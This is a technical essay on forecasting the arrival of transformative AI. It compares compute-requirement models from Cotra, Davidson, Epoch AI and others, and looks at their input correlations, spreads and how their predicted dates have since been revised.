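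The case for a negative correlation between the compute requirement and the rate of algorithmic progress is that a hard problem can both need more compute and be slower to improve on. If a model needs a subjective year of experience before anyone can tell whether a change helped, each experiment takes a lot of compute and researchers learn slowly. If the requirement is 1e38 FLOP, nobody can run anything close to a full-sized test for decades. Cotra gives a similar reason for expecting slower progress on a transformative model than on image classifiers. Nobody has trained such a model, so researchers have to improve it through proxies, and halving its compute might take progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and motor control. These proxies become less like the full model as the requirement grows.

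Investment may have the same effect. If the requirement is low, AI systems become commercially useful sooner and investors will pay for larger training runs, so a low requirement would go with fast growth in spending. Forecasters' attitudes also create a correlation, since people who are optimistic about AI tend to choose both low requirements and fast growth. A forecaster who averages the views of optimists and pessimists therefore introduces a negative correlation between the requirement and growth without having thought about it.

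I would separate how fast algorithms can improve from how far. The argument from waste is strong on how far, since a process 17 OOMs above a known lower figure clearly has more room to improve than one 4 OOMs above it. It is weaker on speed, where the difficulty of running experiments points the other way. Few forecasters expect algorithms to run out of room in the next ten or fifteen years, so dates in that period depend almost entirely on speed, while late dates also depend on how much room there is. The correlation relevant to the early tail could therefore have either sign, but the one relevant to the late tail is probably positive.

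### Counting the same gains twice

A smaller problem is that the definition of the requirement already allows the researchers of 2020 two to five years to experiment. If forecasters also lower the requirement to account for algorithmic progress from 2020 onwards, they may count the gains from those first years twice.

The error is limited. Suppose the algorithmic gains from a window of a years count twice. The gap is then too small by a times the yearly algorithmic gain, and dividing by total growth gives the error in the date:

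error in years = a × (algorithmic growth / total growth)

The error therefore cannot exceed the window. If algorithms provide 0.15 OOMs a year out of a total of 0.42, roughly Cotra's near-term figures for the medium-horizon anchor, the date comes out 0.7 years too early for a two-year window and 1.8 years too early for a five-year one. The overlap is probably only partial, because the imagined researchers spend much of their time learning to use far more compute than anyone had in 2020, which is different work from finding algorithms that need less.

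The allowance also creates a slight negative correlation between the rate of progress and the requirement, because faster progress over the two to five years should lower the requirement more. In the illustrative example, if all the uncertainty about growth came from algorithms, the correlation would be about −0.19 with a five-year allowance and about −0.08 with a two-year allowance.

### Cotra's halving times and caps

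In Part 4 of her report, Cotra gives each anchor its own rate of algorithmic progress and its own limit on total progress. She started from measurements, most of which showed fast progress. The 44-fold gain on AlexNet means that the compute needed halved every 16 months. On fixed hardware, the time to solve a standard set of optimisation problems known as mixed integer programs halved every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. Christiano believed that an older study of six other areas was consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months. Cotra then lengthened the halving times because these were narrow problems with clear benchmarks that many researchers could work on directly. In a passage quoted in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she writes that there was "massive room for judgment" in the adjustment.

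| Anchor | Halving time | Largest total gain | Median in 2020 | Median by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 2 OOMs | 1e28 | 1e26 |
| Short horizon | 3 years | 2 OOMs | 1e31 | 3e29 |
| Genome | 3 years | 3 OOMs | 3e33 | 3e30 |
| Medium horizon | 2 years | 3 OOMs | 3e34 | 3e31 |
| Long horizon | 2 years | 4 OOMs | 1e38 | 1e34 |
| Evolution | 2 years | 5 OOMs | 1e41 | 1e36 |

The short-horizon row is slightly inconsistent, because a gain of 2 OOMs from 1e31 gives 1e29, not 3e29. An unrounded starting point of about 3e31 would give 3e29, and the spacing of the neural network medians also suggests that starting point.

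From each row of the table to the next, the requirement rises, the halving time stays the same or shortens, and the cap stays the same or grows. Cotra therefore built a positive correlation into her forecast, reasoning that a technically harder problem leaves more room for algorithmic progress. With the anchors weighted as in the mixture, an anchor's median exponent has a correlation of 0.98 with its cap and about 0.8 with its yearly rate of improvement.

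The correlation is weaker across all the draws in the simulation, because most of the variance of the requirement lies within the anchors and Cotra applies the same rate and cap to every draw from an anchor. With the spreads estimated for the mixture, the correlation is about 0.6 for the cap and 0.5 for the rate. Someone convinced by the argument from waste could reasonably ask why it should apply between anchors but not within them.

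Giving the anchors different caps narrows the final spread only modestly. Once every anchor has reached its cap, the lifetime and evolution medians are 10 OOMs apart, compared with 13 in 2020, and the spread of the whole mixture falls from 5.7 OOMs to about 5.2. If Cotra had given every anchor the same cap, the spread would have stayed at 5.7. If she had assigned the caps in the opposite order, with 5 OOMs for the lifetime anchor and 2 for evolution, the spread would have grown to about 6.2, and the forecast would have given more probability both to very early dates and to no transformative AI this century.

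### The dates

Cotra's growth rate also changes over time because spending and hardware eventually reach their caps, so a single g describes only part of the forecast. The spending cap rises by 3% a year with GDP, and the hardware cap is 1e24 FLOP per dollar. Her curves level off gradually, but the table approximates each one as a straight line that stops at its cap. It covers the medium-horizon anchor and starts from a GDP of $21 trillion in 2020.

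| Period | What is still growing | Growth in effective compute | Years added if the requirement is one OOM higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 to about 2040 | Algorithms, spending and FLOP per dollar | 0.42 OOMs a year | 2.4 |
| Early 2040s to late 2070s | FLOP per dollar, and spending in line with GDP | 0.13 OOMs a year | 7.5 |
| After the late 2070s | Spending in line with GDP | 0.013 OOMs a year | 78 |

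An error of one OOM in the requirement therefore shifts the date by two or three years if the requirement is low and by many decades if it is very high. This stretches the late half of the date distribution, as uncertainty about g does, even though g is fixed in advance for every year here.

The published dates have this shape. The median is 2052, and Epoch AI's guide puts the 10% point at 2031, only 21 years earlier, and the 90% point after 2100. The 90% point had to fall after 2100 because Cotra reserved 10% of the probability for a requirement above all her anchors. Among the draws that come from an anchor, about 9% are affordable by 2030, 52% by 2050 and 87% by 2100.

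Cotra tested other settings and concluded that plausible medians ranged from 2040 to 2080. By 2022 her own median had moved to 2040. She also thought the forecast's probabilities were too high for early years, since unexpected bottlenecks such as regulation could delay AI, and too low for late years, when researchers would probably have found other routes. Both corrections make the curve steeper, as does a positive correlation between r and g. A forecaster who makes these corrections by judgement and also adds a positive correlation should check that they are not counting the same belief twice.

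### Barnett's criticism

In February 2022, Matthew Barnett, who later worked on the Direct Approach, argued in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* that Cotra's forecast accounted for uncertainty about the compute requirement but not about chip prices, algorithmic progress or willingness to spend. Her distribution for the requirement gives noticeable probability to everything from 1e24 to 1e50 FLOP, while her figures for the other three are single numbers. Barnett thought that including uncertainty about them would make the dates much more uncertain.

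He also objected to the hardware figure, because the price of compute had halved only about every 3.5 years in the previous decade, while Cotra assumed every 2.5. He gave about an 80% chance that her hardware milestones were too optimistic. In the simplified version of her forecast, his rate lowers growth before 2040 only from 0.42 to 0.39 OOMs a year. It matters much more in the middle of the century, when cheaper hardware is almost the only source of growth and each extra OOM would take 10 years instead of 7.5. He wrote that with these two changes the forecast is "both more uncertain and later in the future", which left him close to his earlier view that AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away.

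A reply to the post argued that widening Cotra's distribution also thickens its early tail, so Barnett's point should raise the probability of transformative AI by 2030. In the illustrative example, this is right if r and g are independent, but the effect is small. Letting growth vary raises the chance by year 10 from 4.0% to 5.1% and lowers the chance by year 40 from 98% to 87%. If the correlation is above 0.19, the chance by year 10 falls instead. If growth came in equal, independent parts from hardware, spending and algorithms, and only the algorithmic part had Cotra's implied correlation of 0.5 with the requirement, ρ would be about 0.29 and the chance by year 10 would be 3.4%. The reply is therefore reliably right only if the correlation is zero or negative.

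The three sources of growth are probably not independent. Barnett suggested that if hardware progress is slower than Cotra thought, progress that depends on it, possibly including algorithmic progress, should be slower too. Another commenter argued that past hardware progress came partly from spending more on chip factories, whose cost doubles about every four years, while the world economy doubles about every 25. On that trend, by about 2080 a single leading factory would cost as much as the world economy produces in a year. Others replied that the output of each factory has risen along with its cost. If the three sources have equal spreads and pairwise correlations of 0.5, s_g rises from 0.15 to 0.21. With r and g otherwise independent, the chance by year 10 rises to 6.1% and the chance by year 40 falls to 80%.

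Cotra had accepted part of the criticism before Barnett made it. In 2020, the reader who wanted a wider margin for the model's size also suggested a broad distribution for algorithmic progress, perhaps because several independent processes all limit it. Cotra agreed that the proper method would include uncertainty about progress, said that "this uncertainty would be pretty wide", and listed the issue among the most important directions for further research. The reader's suggestion would lengthen the median wait as well as widen the distribution. If the slowest of three independent processes sets the pace, and each averages 0.5 OOMs a year with a standard deviation of 0.15, typical growth is about 0.38 OOMs a year and the median wait rises from 24 years to about 32.

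Marius Hobbhahn similarly objected that variables such as the rate at which prices fall are "static singular values rather than distributions that change over time", and thought this made the forecast overconfident. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes this criticism with approval and adds that a formal analysis with distributions might have identified algorithmic progress as a crucial input.

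*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* also gives a range for the later dates it derives from the superforecasters' figures. The tournament's organisers ran Cotra's spreadsheet with the median answers, and then with the two ends of a 90% interval for those medians.

| Growth inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 8% | 46% | 78% |
| Superforecasters, aggressive end | 6% | 32% | 71% |
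| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% |
| Superforecasters, conservative end | 1% | 7% | 31% |

The chance by 2050 varies by a factor of more than four between the superforecasters' aggressive and conservative ends. This range could be too wide, because each end moves all the inputs in the same direction, as if they were perfectly correlated. It could also be too narrow, because the interval describes uncertainty about the typical superforecaster's view, which is smaller than the uncertainty about growth itself. Even the aggressive end assumes slower growth than Cotra does.

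Epoch AI's projection of training compute roughly reverses Cotra's approach, treating growth in compute as uncertain and each requirement as a single number. Epoch AI simulated 10,000 paths for the compute used in the largest training run, drawing at random both the growth rates and the date when today's fast growth gives way to the slower historical trend. For 2025 the median path reached about 8e25 FLOP, with a range from about 2e25 to 1.4e26. Epoch AI then counted how many of the six anchors' median requirements each year's compute would cover, and the count for 2025 was zero. To include both kinds of uncertainty, a forecaster has to draw a requirement and a growth path in every trial and record the first year in which the path reaches the requirement.

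## Simulation: forecasting models run with varied inputs

The model in Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) samples both a compute requirement and a growth path in each trial. Davidson starts from Cotra's requirement but replaces her fixed curves for prices, spending and algorithms with an economic model. In it, AI that can do part of AI research speeds up the rest, so effective compute grows faster as the largest training run approaches the requirement.

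### The effective FLOP gap

The main new input is the effective FLOP gap. It is the effective compute needed to train AI that can readily do all cognitive tasks, divided by the effective compute needed to train AI that can readily do 20% of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means organisations could profitably use the AI for a task within a year.

Davidson's best guess is that full automation needs 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more training compute than AI that can do a fifth of cognitive work, so if full automation needs 1e36 FLOP, the less capable AI needs 1e32. He thinks any gap from 1 to 8 OOMs is plausible, and the evidence is thin. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger than GPT-2's, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size would cross the gap, which gives 5 OOMs. People with brains 10% larger score about 5 IQ points higher on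 average. Extending that trend to a brain ten times larger gives 120 points, which he takes to mean a gap of only 1 or 2 OOMs. If short-horizon training is enough for the first fifth of tasks but the rest need long-horizon training, the gap is more than 5 OOMs.

When AI takes over some research tasks, people can concentrate on the others. If AI does half the tasks and keeps pace, research goes twice as fast. It could go faster if the AI does far more of its half than people used to, though the human half would then limit the gain. If AI does a share x of the tasks, Davidson's best guesses for the speed-up range from 1/(1 − x) to 1/(1 − x)³, or from 2 to 8 times when x is a half.

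He estimates the total effect with a simple calculation. Let u be the share of tasks that people still do, and suppose that without any speed-up u would fall steadily from 1 to 0 in one unit of time. If research instead runs 1/u times as fast, going from u to 0 takes u²/2 units rather than u. At 20% automation u is 0.8, so reaching full automation takes another 0.32 units instead of 0.8, which is 2.5 times faster. The full simulation gives about the same speed-up. With his best-guess inputs, crossing the gap takes about 12 years on human investment alone and about 5 with automation.

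### Why growth depends on the requirement

A simplified version shows what this does to dates. Suppose effective compute is 1e24 FLOP today and grows by 0.5 OOMs a year until AI can do 20% of tasks, then 2.5 times as fast until it can do all of them. If r is the exponent of the requirement and G is the gap in OOMs, the wait in years is

T = (r − 24 − G) / 0.5 + G / 1.25 = 2(r − 24) − 1.2G

With a gap of 4 OOMs, three requirements give these results.

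| Requirement | Wait | Average growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1e30 FLOP | 7.2 years | 0.83 OOMs a year |
| 1e36 FLOP | 19.2 years | 0.63 OOMs a year |
| 1e42 FLOP | 31.2 years | 0.58 OOMs a year |

Average growth falls as the requirement rises, although the gap and the starting growth rate are the same in every row, because the early period of fast growth is a larger share of a shorter wait. A forecaster could therefore draw every input independently and still get a negative correlation between the requirement and average growth, which makes both very early and very late dates more likely. If the requirement has a spread of 4 OOMs, the wait in this example has a standard deviation of 8 years. Using the middle row's average growth for every requirement would reduce that to 6.4 years.

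Average growth does not depend on the requirement if the gap widens in proportion to the distance. For example, when G is always a third of r − 24, average growth is 0.63 OOMs a year.

The minus sign in front of 1.2G surprises many readers. If the requirement stays the same, a wider gap brings full automation closer, because AI starts speeding up research earlier, but it also slows the transition from 20% to 100%. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, one reviewer's answers to Davidson, advises him to point this out wherever it comes up. The reviewer also thinks Davidson underestimates the gap, because he seems to average the lower bounds given by AI capabilities in different domains when he should take the largest. Accepting this argument would make the dates in his model earlier and the transition slower.

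Davidson compares three scenarios with Cotra's dates for transformative AI. His own dates are for AI that could readily automate nearly all cognitive work, which he assumes needs ten times as much compute.

| Requirement for full automation | Gap | Implied requirement for 20% | Cotra's method | Davidson's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e33 FLOP | 3 OOMs | 1e30 FLOP | 2043 | 2038 |
| 1e36 FLOP | 4 OOMs | 1e32 FLOP | 2050 | 2044 |
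| 1e39 FLOP | 6 OOMs | 1e33 FLOP | 2062 | 2050 |

Raising the compute requirement by 6 OOMs delays the date by 19 years with Cotra's method and by 12 with Davidson's. Part of the difference arises because Davidson widens the gap between the requirement and the compute at which AI begins to help much, so the latter rises by only 3 OOMs. One number in the last row may be wrong, because he lists the shift between the two methods as 8 years but the dates are 12 years apart. If the shift is right, his date should be 2054 and the delay 16 years.

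### What the simulation drew

Epoch AI ran the model 10,000 times, each time drawing a compute requirement from Davidson's modified version of Cotra's distribution. Davidson shifted the distribution up by one order of magnitude, because full automation is a higher bar than transformative AI, and reduced from 10% to 4% the chance that training needs more compute than evolution used.

The other inputs include the FLOP gap, growth in several kinds of AI investment, and how much progress each doubling of research spending produces. For each, Davidson chose a conservative value, a best guess and an aggressive value. Half the draws are log-uniform between the conservative value and the best guess, and the other half between the best guess and the aggressive value, so the best guess is the median and no draw falls outside the range.

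The notes to the code (Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*) describe the same three values as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of a distribution. Using a bell curve with those percentiles would barely change the spread. If the ends are one OOM either side of the best guess, the spread would be 0.61, compared with 0.58 in Davidson's version. But the bell curve would put a tenth of the draws for each input outside its range. With ten independent inputs, about two-thirds of the runs would have at least one such draw.

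Davidson and Epoch AI did not draw the inputs independently. They set rank correlations between them, which depend only on the order of each input's values, so the method works for distributions of any shape. Davidson describes three of these correlations as the most important. Each can widen or narrow the results, and its effect on dates can differ from its effect on the length of the transition.

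| Correlation | Davidson's reason | Effect on the spread of dates | Effect on the spread of transition lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, between growth in different kinds of AI investment | If spending in one area grows quickly, it probably does in others | Wider | Wider |
| Medium, between the requirement and the FLOP gap | Long-horizon training would make full automation much harder than partial automation | Narrower | Wider |
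| Medium, between a low requirement and fast growth in investment | Investment starts from a lower base, so it can grow faster | Wider | Wider |

The middle row follows from the minus sign in the formula. A high requirement delays the date and a wide gap brings it forward, so their effects partly cancel when they occur together. In the simplified version, if the requirement has a spread of 4 OOMs and the gap has a spread of 2, the standard deviation of the wait is 8.4 years when they are independent and 7.1 when their correlation is 0.5. But a high requirement and a wide gap both make the transition slower, so the same correlation makes very fast and very slow transitions more common. Davidson thought he had probably set the correlations too high, which would exaggerate the extremes, while the hard limits on the inputs understate them.

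The simulation also contains a correlation between the requirement and the gap that Davidson did not set directly. It rejected any draw implying that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. For example, a requirement of 1e28 FLOP and a gap of 4 OOMs would put 20% automation at 1e24 FLOP, below the 3e24 FLOP that Davidson gives for the largest run at the time. After a rejection, the simulation kept the requirement, because Cotra had already removed very low values from it, and redrew the other inputs. Low requirements therefore remained only with narrow gaps, and the median gap fell from 4 OOMs to 3.3.

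### The dates

The second run uses a more aggressive distribution for the compute requirement, with a median of about 1e31 FLOP instead of 1e36. The table gives the first year in which AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks.

| Percentile | Median requirement 1e36 | Median requirement 1e31 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2025.7 | 2024.8 | 0.9 years |
| 10% | 2029.6 | 2027.0 | 2.6 years |
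| 20% | 2032.7 | 2028.6 | 4.1 years |
| 50% | 2043.3 | 2033.7 | 9.6 years |
| 80% | 2070.3 | 2044.1 | 26.2 years |
| 90% | 2100 or later | 2054.9 | At least 45 years |
| 99% | 2100 or later | 2100 or later | – |

Open Philanthropy states these requirements for 2020 algorithms, while Epoch AI states them for 2022 algorithms on the website where it published the runs. The choice matters little because Davidson assumes that algorithms double in efficiency every 2.5 years, so two years of progress amounts to 0.24 OOMs, or about half a year at the median.

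Lowering the median compute requirement by 5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) brings the median date forward by about two years per OOM, the 80th percentile by more than five years, and the 10th by only half a year. Early dates can't move much because they are already close to the present. Late dates move more because growth in the model slows once spending reaches its limit as a share of the economy. The earliest 1% of dates in both runs are already in the past.

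The median of 2043 is ten years earlier than Cotra's method gives with the same distribution for the requirement. Davidson attributes about six years of the difference to AI speeding up research and the economy, and about two to faster growth in spending on the largest training run. The model still has a long tail of late dates, with 11% of runs not reaching full automation before 2100, compared with 22% in Cotra's forecast. Up to 6 points of that 11-point difference could come from Davidson giving less probability to a requirement above evolution's.

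### How much the requirement matters

Epoch AI's parameter importance analysis, which it calls a superficial sensitivity analysis, changes one input at a time from its conservative to its aggressive value and holds the others at their best guesses. The compute requirement has the largest effect on the length of the transition, followed by the FLOP gap, the penalty for having many researchers work in parallel, and the returns to software research. The analysis does not rank inputs by their effect on the date.

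The two runs in the table allow a rough estimate of how much the compute requirement contributes to the spread in dates. Lowering the requirement by 5 OOMs moved the median date 9.6 years earlier, or 1.9 years per OOM. If the requirement has a spread of 5 to 5.7 OOMs, its 20th percentile is 4.2 to 4.8 OOMs below its median, which on its own would bring the date forward by about 8 or 9 years. In the full simulation, the 20th percentile is 10.6 years before the median. Squaring the ratio of these two gaps in years suggests that the requirement accounts for 60% to 75% of the variance on the early side. This estimate assumes that the two distributions for the requirement have the same shape and ignores the requirement's correlations with other inputs, so it could easily be off by 10 or 20 percentage points.

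In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer objects that testing inputs one at a time is misleading if an input's effect depends on the values of the others. The reviewer asks for two other measures: the average effect of changing an input over all the values the others might take, and the correlation between each input and the date across the Monte Carlo runs.

These measures can disagree even about the direction of an effect. In the simplified version, with a correlation of 0.5 between requirement and gap, widening the gap by one OOM always brings the date forward by 1.2 years for a given requirement. Yet across the runs, wide gaps go with slightly later dates (a correlation of about 0.2), because they tend to come with high requirements, which delay the date.

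### Assumptions that no input varies

A simulation can vary only the quantities its author made inputs. Davidson's code calculates the compute needed for every level of automation from two numbers, the requirement and the gap. The table shows the thresholds for his best guesses and for a forecaster who thinks the hardest tasks need 3 orders of magnitude more compute but agrees with him about the first 20%.

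| Share of tasks automated | Requirement 1e36, gap 4 OOMs | Requirement 1e39, gap 7 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1e36 | 1e39 |
| 50% | 5e33 | 1e35 |
| 20% | 1e32 | 1e32 |
| 10% | 1e31 | 3e30 |
| 5% | 4e30 | 3e29 |
| First tasks | 1e30 | 3e28 |

In the model, raising the compute requirement for the hardest tasks lowers it for the easiest ones, by 1.5 orders of magnitude for the very first. Investors "wake up" when AI can automate 6% of tasks, and this update brings that moment forward by about two and a half years. There is no obvious reason why it should, since learning that long-horizon training takes more compute than expected gives no information about how easily AI can answer routine emails.

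The rule also affects the date of full automation. Suppose a forecaster thinks that one clever technique would take AI from 20% to 100% automation at about 1e32 FLOP. Davidson's code then puts full automation a little over a year earlier than Davidson's best guess, but if the thresholds for easy tasks stay where they were, it comes 3.4 years earlier. More Monte Carlo runs would not reveal this difference, because every run uses the same rule.

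Another fixed rule is that effective compute is hardware multiplied by software. The reviewer argues that better algorithms can help more at larger scales, and cites a 2021 comparison of two kinds of neural network, LSTMs and the newer transformers. An LSTM needed more compute than a transformer to perform as well, and the ratio grew with the size of the run. Beyond the point where the two needed equal compute, the LSTM's compute grew as the transformer's raised to the power 1.18. If this trend held from 1e24 to 1e36 FLOP, algorithmic gains measured at the smaller scale would be about 150 times too low at the larger one. If three such improvements were still to come, the combined error would be a factor of several million.

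This would narrow the distribution as well as lower its centre. An improvement that divides every requirement by the same number leaves the width unchanged, but one that divides the exponent by 1.18 also divides the spread by 1.18, because a requirement of 1e41 falls by more OOMs than one of 1e28. Three such improvements would cut a spread of 5.7 OOMs to about 3.5. The evidence for this large effect is one comparison between two architectures, and the later improvements are hypothetical. Still, the effect provides a concrete mechanism for the positive correlation between the requirement and algorithmic progress that Cotra built into her caps.

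The reviewer also complains that the forecasting model leaves out, by default, the trade-off between training an AI and running it. Developers can often get the performance of a larger AI by letting a smaller one think for longer, which Davidson thinks could lower the training requirement by 1 to 3 OOMs. Including this trade-off in the best-guess scenario brings full automation forward by about five years. Like the compute used by the environment in the evolution anchor, it can only move the requirement in one direction, so leaving it out biases the central estimate.

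### Cotra's requirement with other people's trends

One test varied the inputs differently, by running Cotra's requirement with superforecasters' trends. The Forecasting Research Institute inferred these trends from its 2022 tournament, in which 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each relevant question. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* gives their values.

| Input | Cotra | Median superforecaster |
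|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar at the start | 3.8e18 (2025) | 7e17 (2024) |
| Years for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Cost of the largest training run at the start | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Years for spending on the largest run to double | 2.5 | 8.4 |
| Years for algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 | 1.6 |

The superforecasters expected faster progress on algorithms than Cotra did and slower progress on everything else. But their question about algorithms covered image classification up to 2030, where progress is easier to make and to measure. Some of the gap in FLOP per dollar arises because the tournament asked for a chip's retail price, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get.

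Multiplying the starting values gives 2.5e25 FLOP for the superforecasters and 3.8e27 for Cotra, a difference of 2.2 OOMs. The superforecasters' growth rates add up to about 0.3 OOMs a year at first, so their lower start puts them about seven years behind. At their rate, algorithmic progress would reach Cotra's cap of 3 OOMs for the medium-horizon anchor in 16 years. After that, growth would come only from hardware and spending, at 0.11 OOMs a year, or nine years per OOM. This is why the superforecasters' optimism about algorithms makes little difference, and why the institute found that the doubling time for spending was the biggest single cause of the gap with Cotra.

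With these inputs, the chance that the compute is affordable rises from about 20% by 2050 to about 35% by 2070. But in a survey at the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster gave only a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070.

Some of this difference comes from the definitions. The survey defined transformative AI as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%, whereas the calculation estimates when somebody can pay for a training run. The same superforecasters gave a 13% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070, which the survey defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or an equally profound transformation. Their answers were also inconsistent, because they gave a 3% chance of growth above 15% by 2100, which is lower than the chance they gave for it by 2070.

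Even so, a factor of nine is too large to be explained by wording alone. If the compute requirement follows a bell curve with a spread of 5.7 OOMs, lowering the probability from 35% to 3.75% would mean raising the median requirement by about 8 OOMs. The other option is to keep the median, which is still out of reach in 2070, and narrow the spread to about 1.2 OOMs. It seems unlikely that the superforecasters believed either. A simpler explanation is that they saw only about a one in nine chance that affordable compute would lead to explosive growth by then. The institute says they would probably reject the assumptions of Cotra's model. If so, varying the inputs tells us little about the superforecasters' uncertainty, because most of it is about whether the model applies.

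### Choosing the width directly

In 2023, Barnett gave a distribution for the compute requirement without multiplying factors. He centred it on about 1e32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a spread of about 3 orders of magnitude, so its 90% interval runs from 1e27 to 1e37 FLOP. He started from the distribution produced by the Direct Approach, whose peak one reader put at roughly 1e35 FLOP. Because that approach gives an upper bound, he moved the distribution down by a few orders of magnitude, choosing the size of the shift by judgement.

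Barnett defended the result by comparing it with existing models. GPT-4 took about 1e25 FLOP to train, and he thought GPT-3 and GPT-4 were about 3 OOMs apart in effective compute, so a requirement of 1e32 FLOP is about 2.3 more improvements of that size. The reader counted 2 OOMs per improvement, in physical FLOP, and thought two more would be enough, which gives 1e29 FLOP. The two estimates start from the same models but differ by 3 OOMs, as much as Barnett's whole spread.

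One advantage of his narrower distribution over Cotra's is that it hardly needs cutting at the low end, because it gives only a 1% chance that GPT-4's compute would have been enough. A bell curve with the centre and spread estimated for Cotra's mixture would give about 5%.

However, the compute requirement explains little of the disagreement about near-term dates. Davidson's aggressive run, with a median only one OOM lower, gives about a 28% chance of full automation before 2030. Barnett's post first gave 2% for transformative AI, which he considered a lower bar. He attributed the difference mainly to regulation, war, slow progress in robotics and the chance that the model is wrong. After readers objected, he raised the figure to 5% and later to 18%, but said that his views had changed much less and that the forecasting site's sliders had made the earlier curve hard to draw.

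Davidson also widened his simulation's range by judgement, because he thought it was too narrow even with many uncertain inputs. His personal 80% interval for the time from 20% to 100% automation is 0.3 to 20 years. The upper end is 67 times the lower end, compared with 16 times in the Monte Carlo results, while the medians are almost the same. He reduced the lower end because he thinks there is about a 6% chance that AI will improve in a sudden jump, and raised the upper end because the model leaves out delays in deploying AI and moving workers to new tasks.

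### Models based on time horizons

The AI Futures model, released in December 2025, extrapolates a different measurement, the time horizon. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates this as the length of task, in human working time, that a system can complete with a 50% chance of success. The model's inputs include how long the horizon currently takes to double, for which one of the developers uses a median of 5.5 months, and how much harder each further doubling becomes. The model also estimates how much AI speeds up software research, and that developer's inputs put the initial speedup at only 1.1 times.

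The wait is then roughly the number of doublings left multiplied by the time each takes, so an error in either factor multiplies the wait. In the compute models, an error of a factor of ten in the requirement instead adds a number of years to the wait. If the number of doublings has a spread of 0.2 OOMs, the time per doubling has a spread of 0.15, and the two are independent, the 90% interval for the wait spans a factor of 6.6. With a correlation of 0.5, it spans a factor of 10.

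One belief can affect several of these inputs. Critics of the forecasting model argue that recent gains came partly from expensive methods, such as letting AI models think for longer, that AI companies were scaling up from a low base. If so, the current doubling time is too optimistic, and later doublings will probably be harder. The forecast's developer said that accepting this argument would lead to a slower doubling time. The developer had already responded to a related worry, that long training tasks will be hard to create, by making later doublings harder in the model and then lengthening the final forecast by judgement. Drawing the doubling time and the growth in difficulty independently would ignore that both depend on the same belief.

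## Measurements: the inputs since 2020

Cotra and Davidson had to guess how fast effective compute would grow. Epoch AI has fitted trends to later training runs, and two reviewers have compared the guesses with those trends. John Crox put the trends into Davidson's model in 2025, and Scott Alexander used them in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* to work out where Cotra went wrong.

### Assumed and observed growth

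Each entry below is a yearly multiple, so 1.4 means growth of 40% a year. Cotra's column describes her medium-horizon anchor after 2025.

| Quantity | Cotra | Davidson | Observed (Alexander) | Observed (Crox) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute of the largest run | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 4 to 5 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.4 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 3 |
| Effective compute | 2.6 | 2.5 | 10.7 | about 12 |

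Alexander gives the assumed total growth as 3.6 times a year. This is probably a mistake, because the assumed inputs multiply to about 2.5, and 3.6 is also his figure for the observed growth in physical compute.

Alexander blames the error mainly on algorithmic progress. He thinks both forecasters were close on spending and the price of compute, though they ignored the growing length of training runs. But physical compute also accounts for much of Davidson's error. His total was too low by 0.63 orders of magnitude a year, with 0.36 from algorithms and 0.27 from physical compute.

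The two observed totals differ because they use different growth rates for physical compute. Alexander multiplies separate trends for spending, price and run length to get 3.6 times a year. Crox uses Epoch AI's direct measurement of growth in training runs, which is 4 to 5 times a year. He noticed that spending growth of 2.6 times a year and a price improvement of 1.35 times multiply to 3.5, but measured training compute grew 4.6 times a year. This mismatch probably arises because each trend covers different models and years. The disagreement between the totals hardly affects a forecast, since closing a gap of 11.5 OOMs takes 11.2 years at the slower rate and 10.7 at the faster one. The two accounts aren't independent, because both rely on Epoch AI.

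Cotra projected that the largest training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released early that year, cost about $400 million. Spending is hard to compare, though, because developers now use most of their research compute for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Such a company could make its largest run several times bigger without buying more chips, an increase equal to most of a year's growth in effective compute.

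### What Crox's changes did to the dates

Crox replaced the growth rates with Epoch AI's and the compute requirement with a lower one that he inferred from what AI could already do.

To estimate the compute needed for full automation, Crox guessed that the systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. He based this partly on a METR test where they scored about as well as human researchers who had four hours. He put their effective compute at about 1e27 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, partly by using the prices companies charged to estimate the size of their models. Davidson's best guess is that AI needs 6 orders of magnitude more compute to go from automating 1% of tasks to automating all of them. Starting from 2.5%, Crox calculated that full automation needs about 2e32 FLOP, compared with 1e36 in the original model.

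| Version of the model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| Original | 2040 |
| New growth rates only | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

Lowering the compute requirement by 3.7 orders of magnitude brought the date forward by eight years at the old growth rates but by only about six at the new ones.

The weakest input is the 2.5% automated share. If each doubling of this share takes the same amount of extra compute, a forecaster who guesses 1% gets a compute requirement 3 orders of magnitude higher than one who guesses 10%, and Crox considers both plausible. Nobody had directly measured the share, so he replaced one quantity estimated by judgment (the brain's computation and everything multiplied by it) with another.

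He also worked out scenarios by hand, with spending growth slowing as training runs become too expensive. His central scenario reaches full automation in 2027 or 2028, the aggressive one in 2026 and the conservative one around 2035, and he gives a mean of 2030. The aggressive scenario combines fast growth, high automation today and a narrow gap, while the conservative one combines slow growth, low automation today and a wide gap. If his inputs are independent, combining all the low ends and all the high ends should make the range too wide, yet it covers only about nine years.

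### Years per order of magnitude

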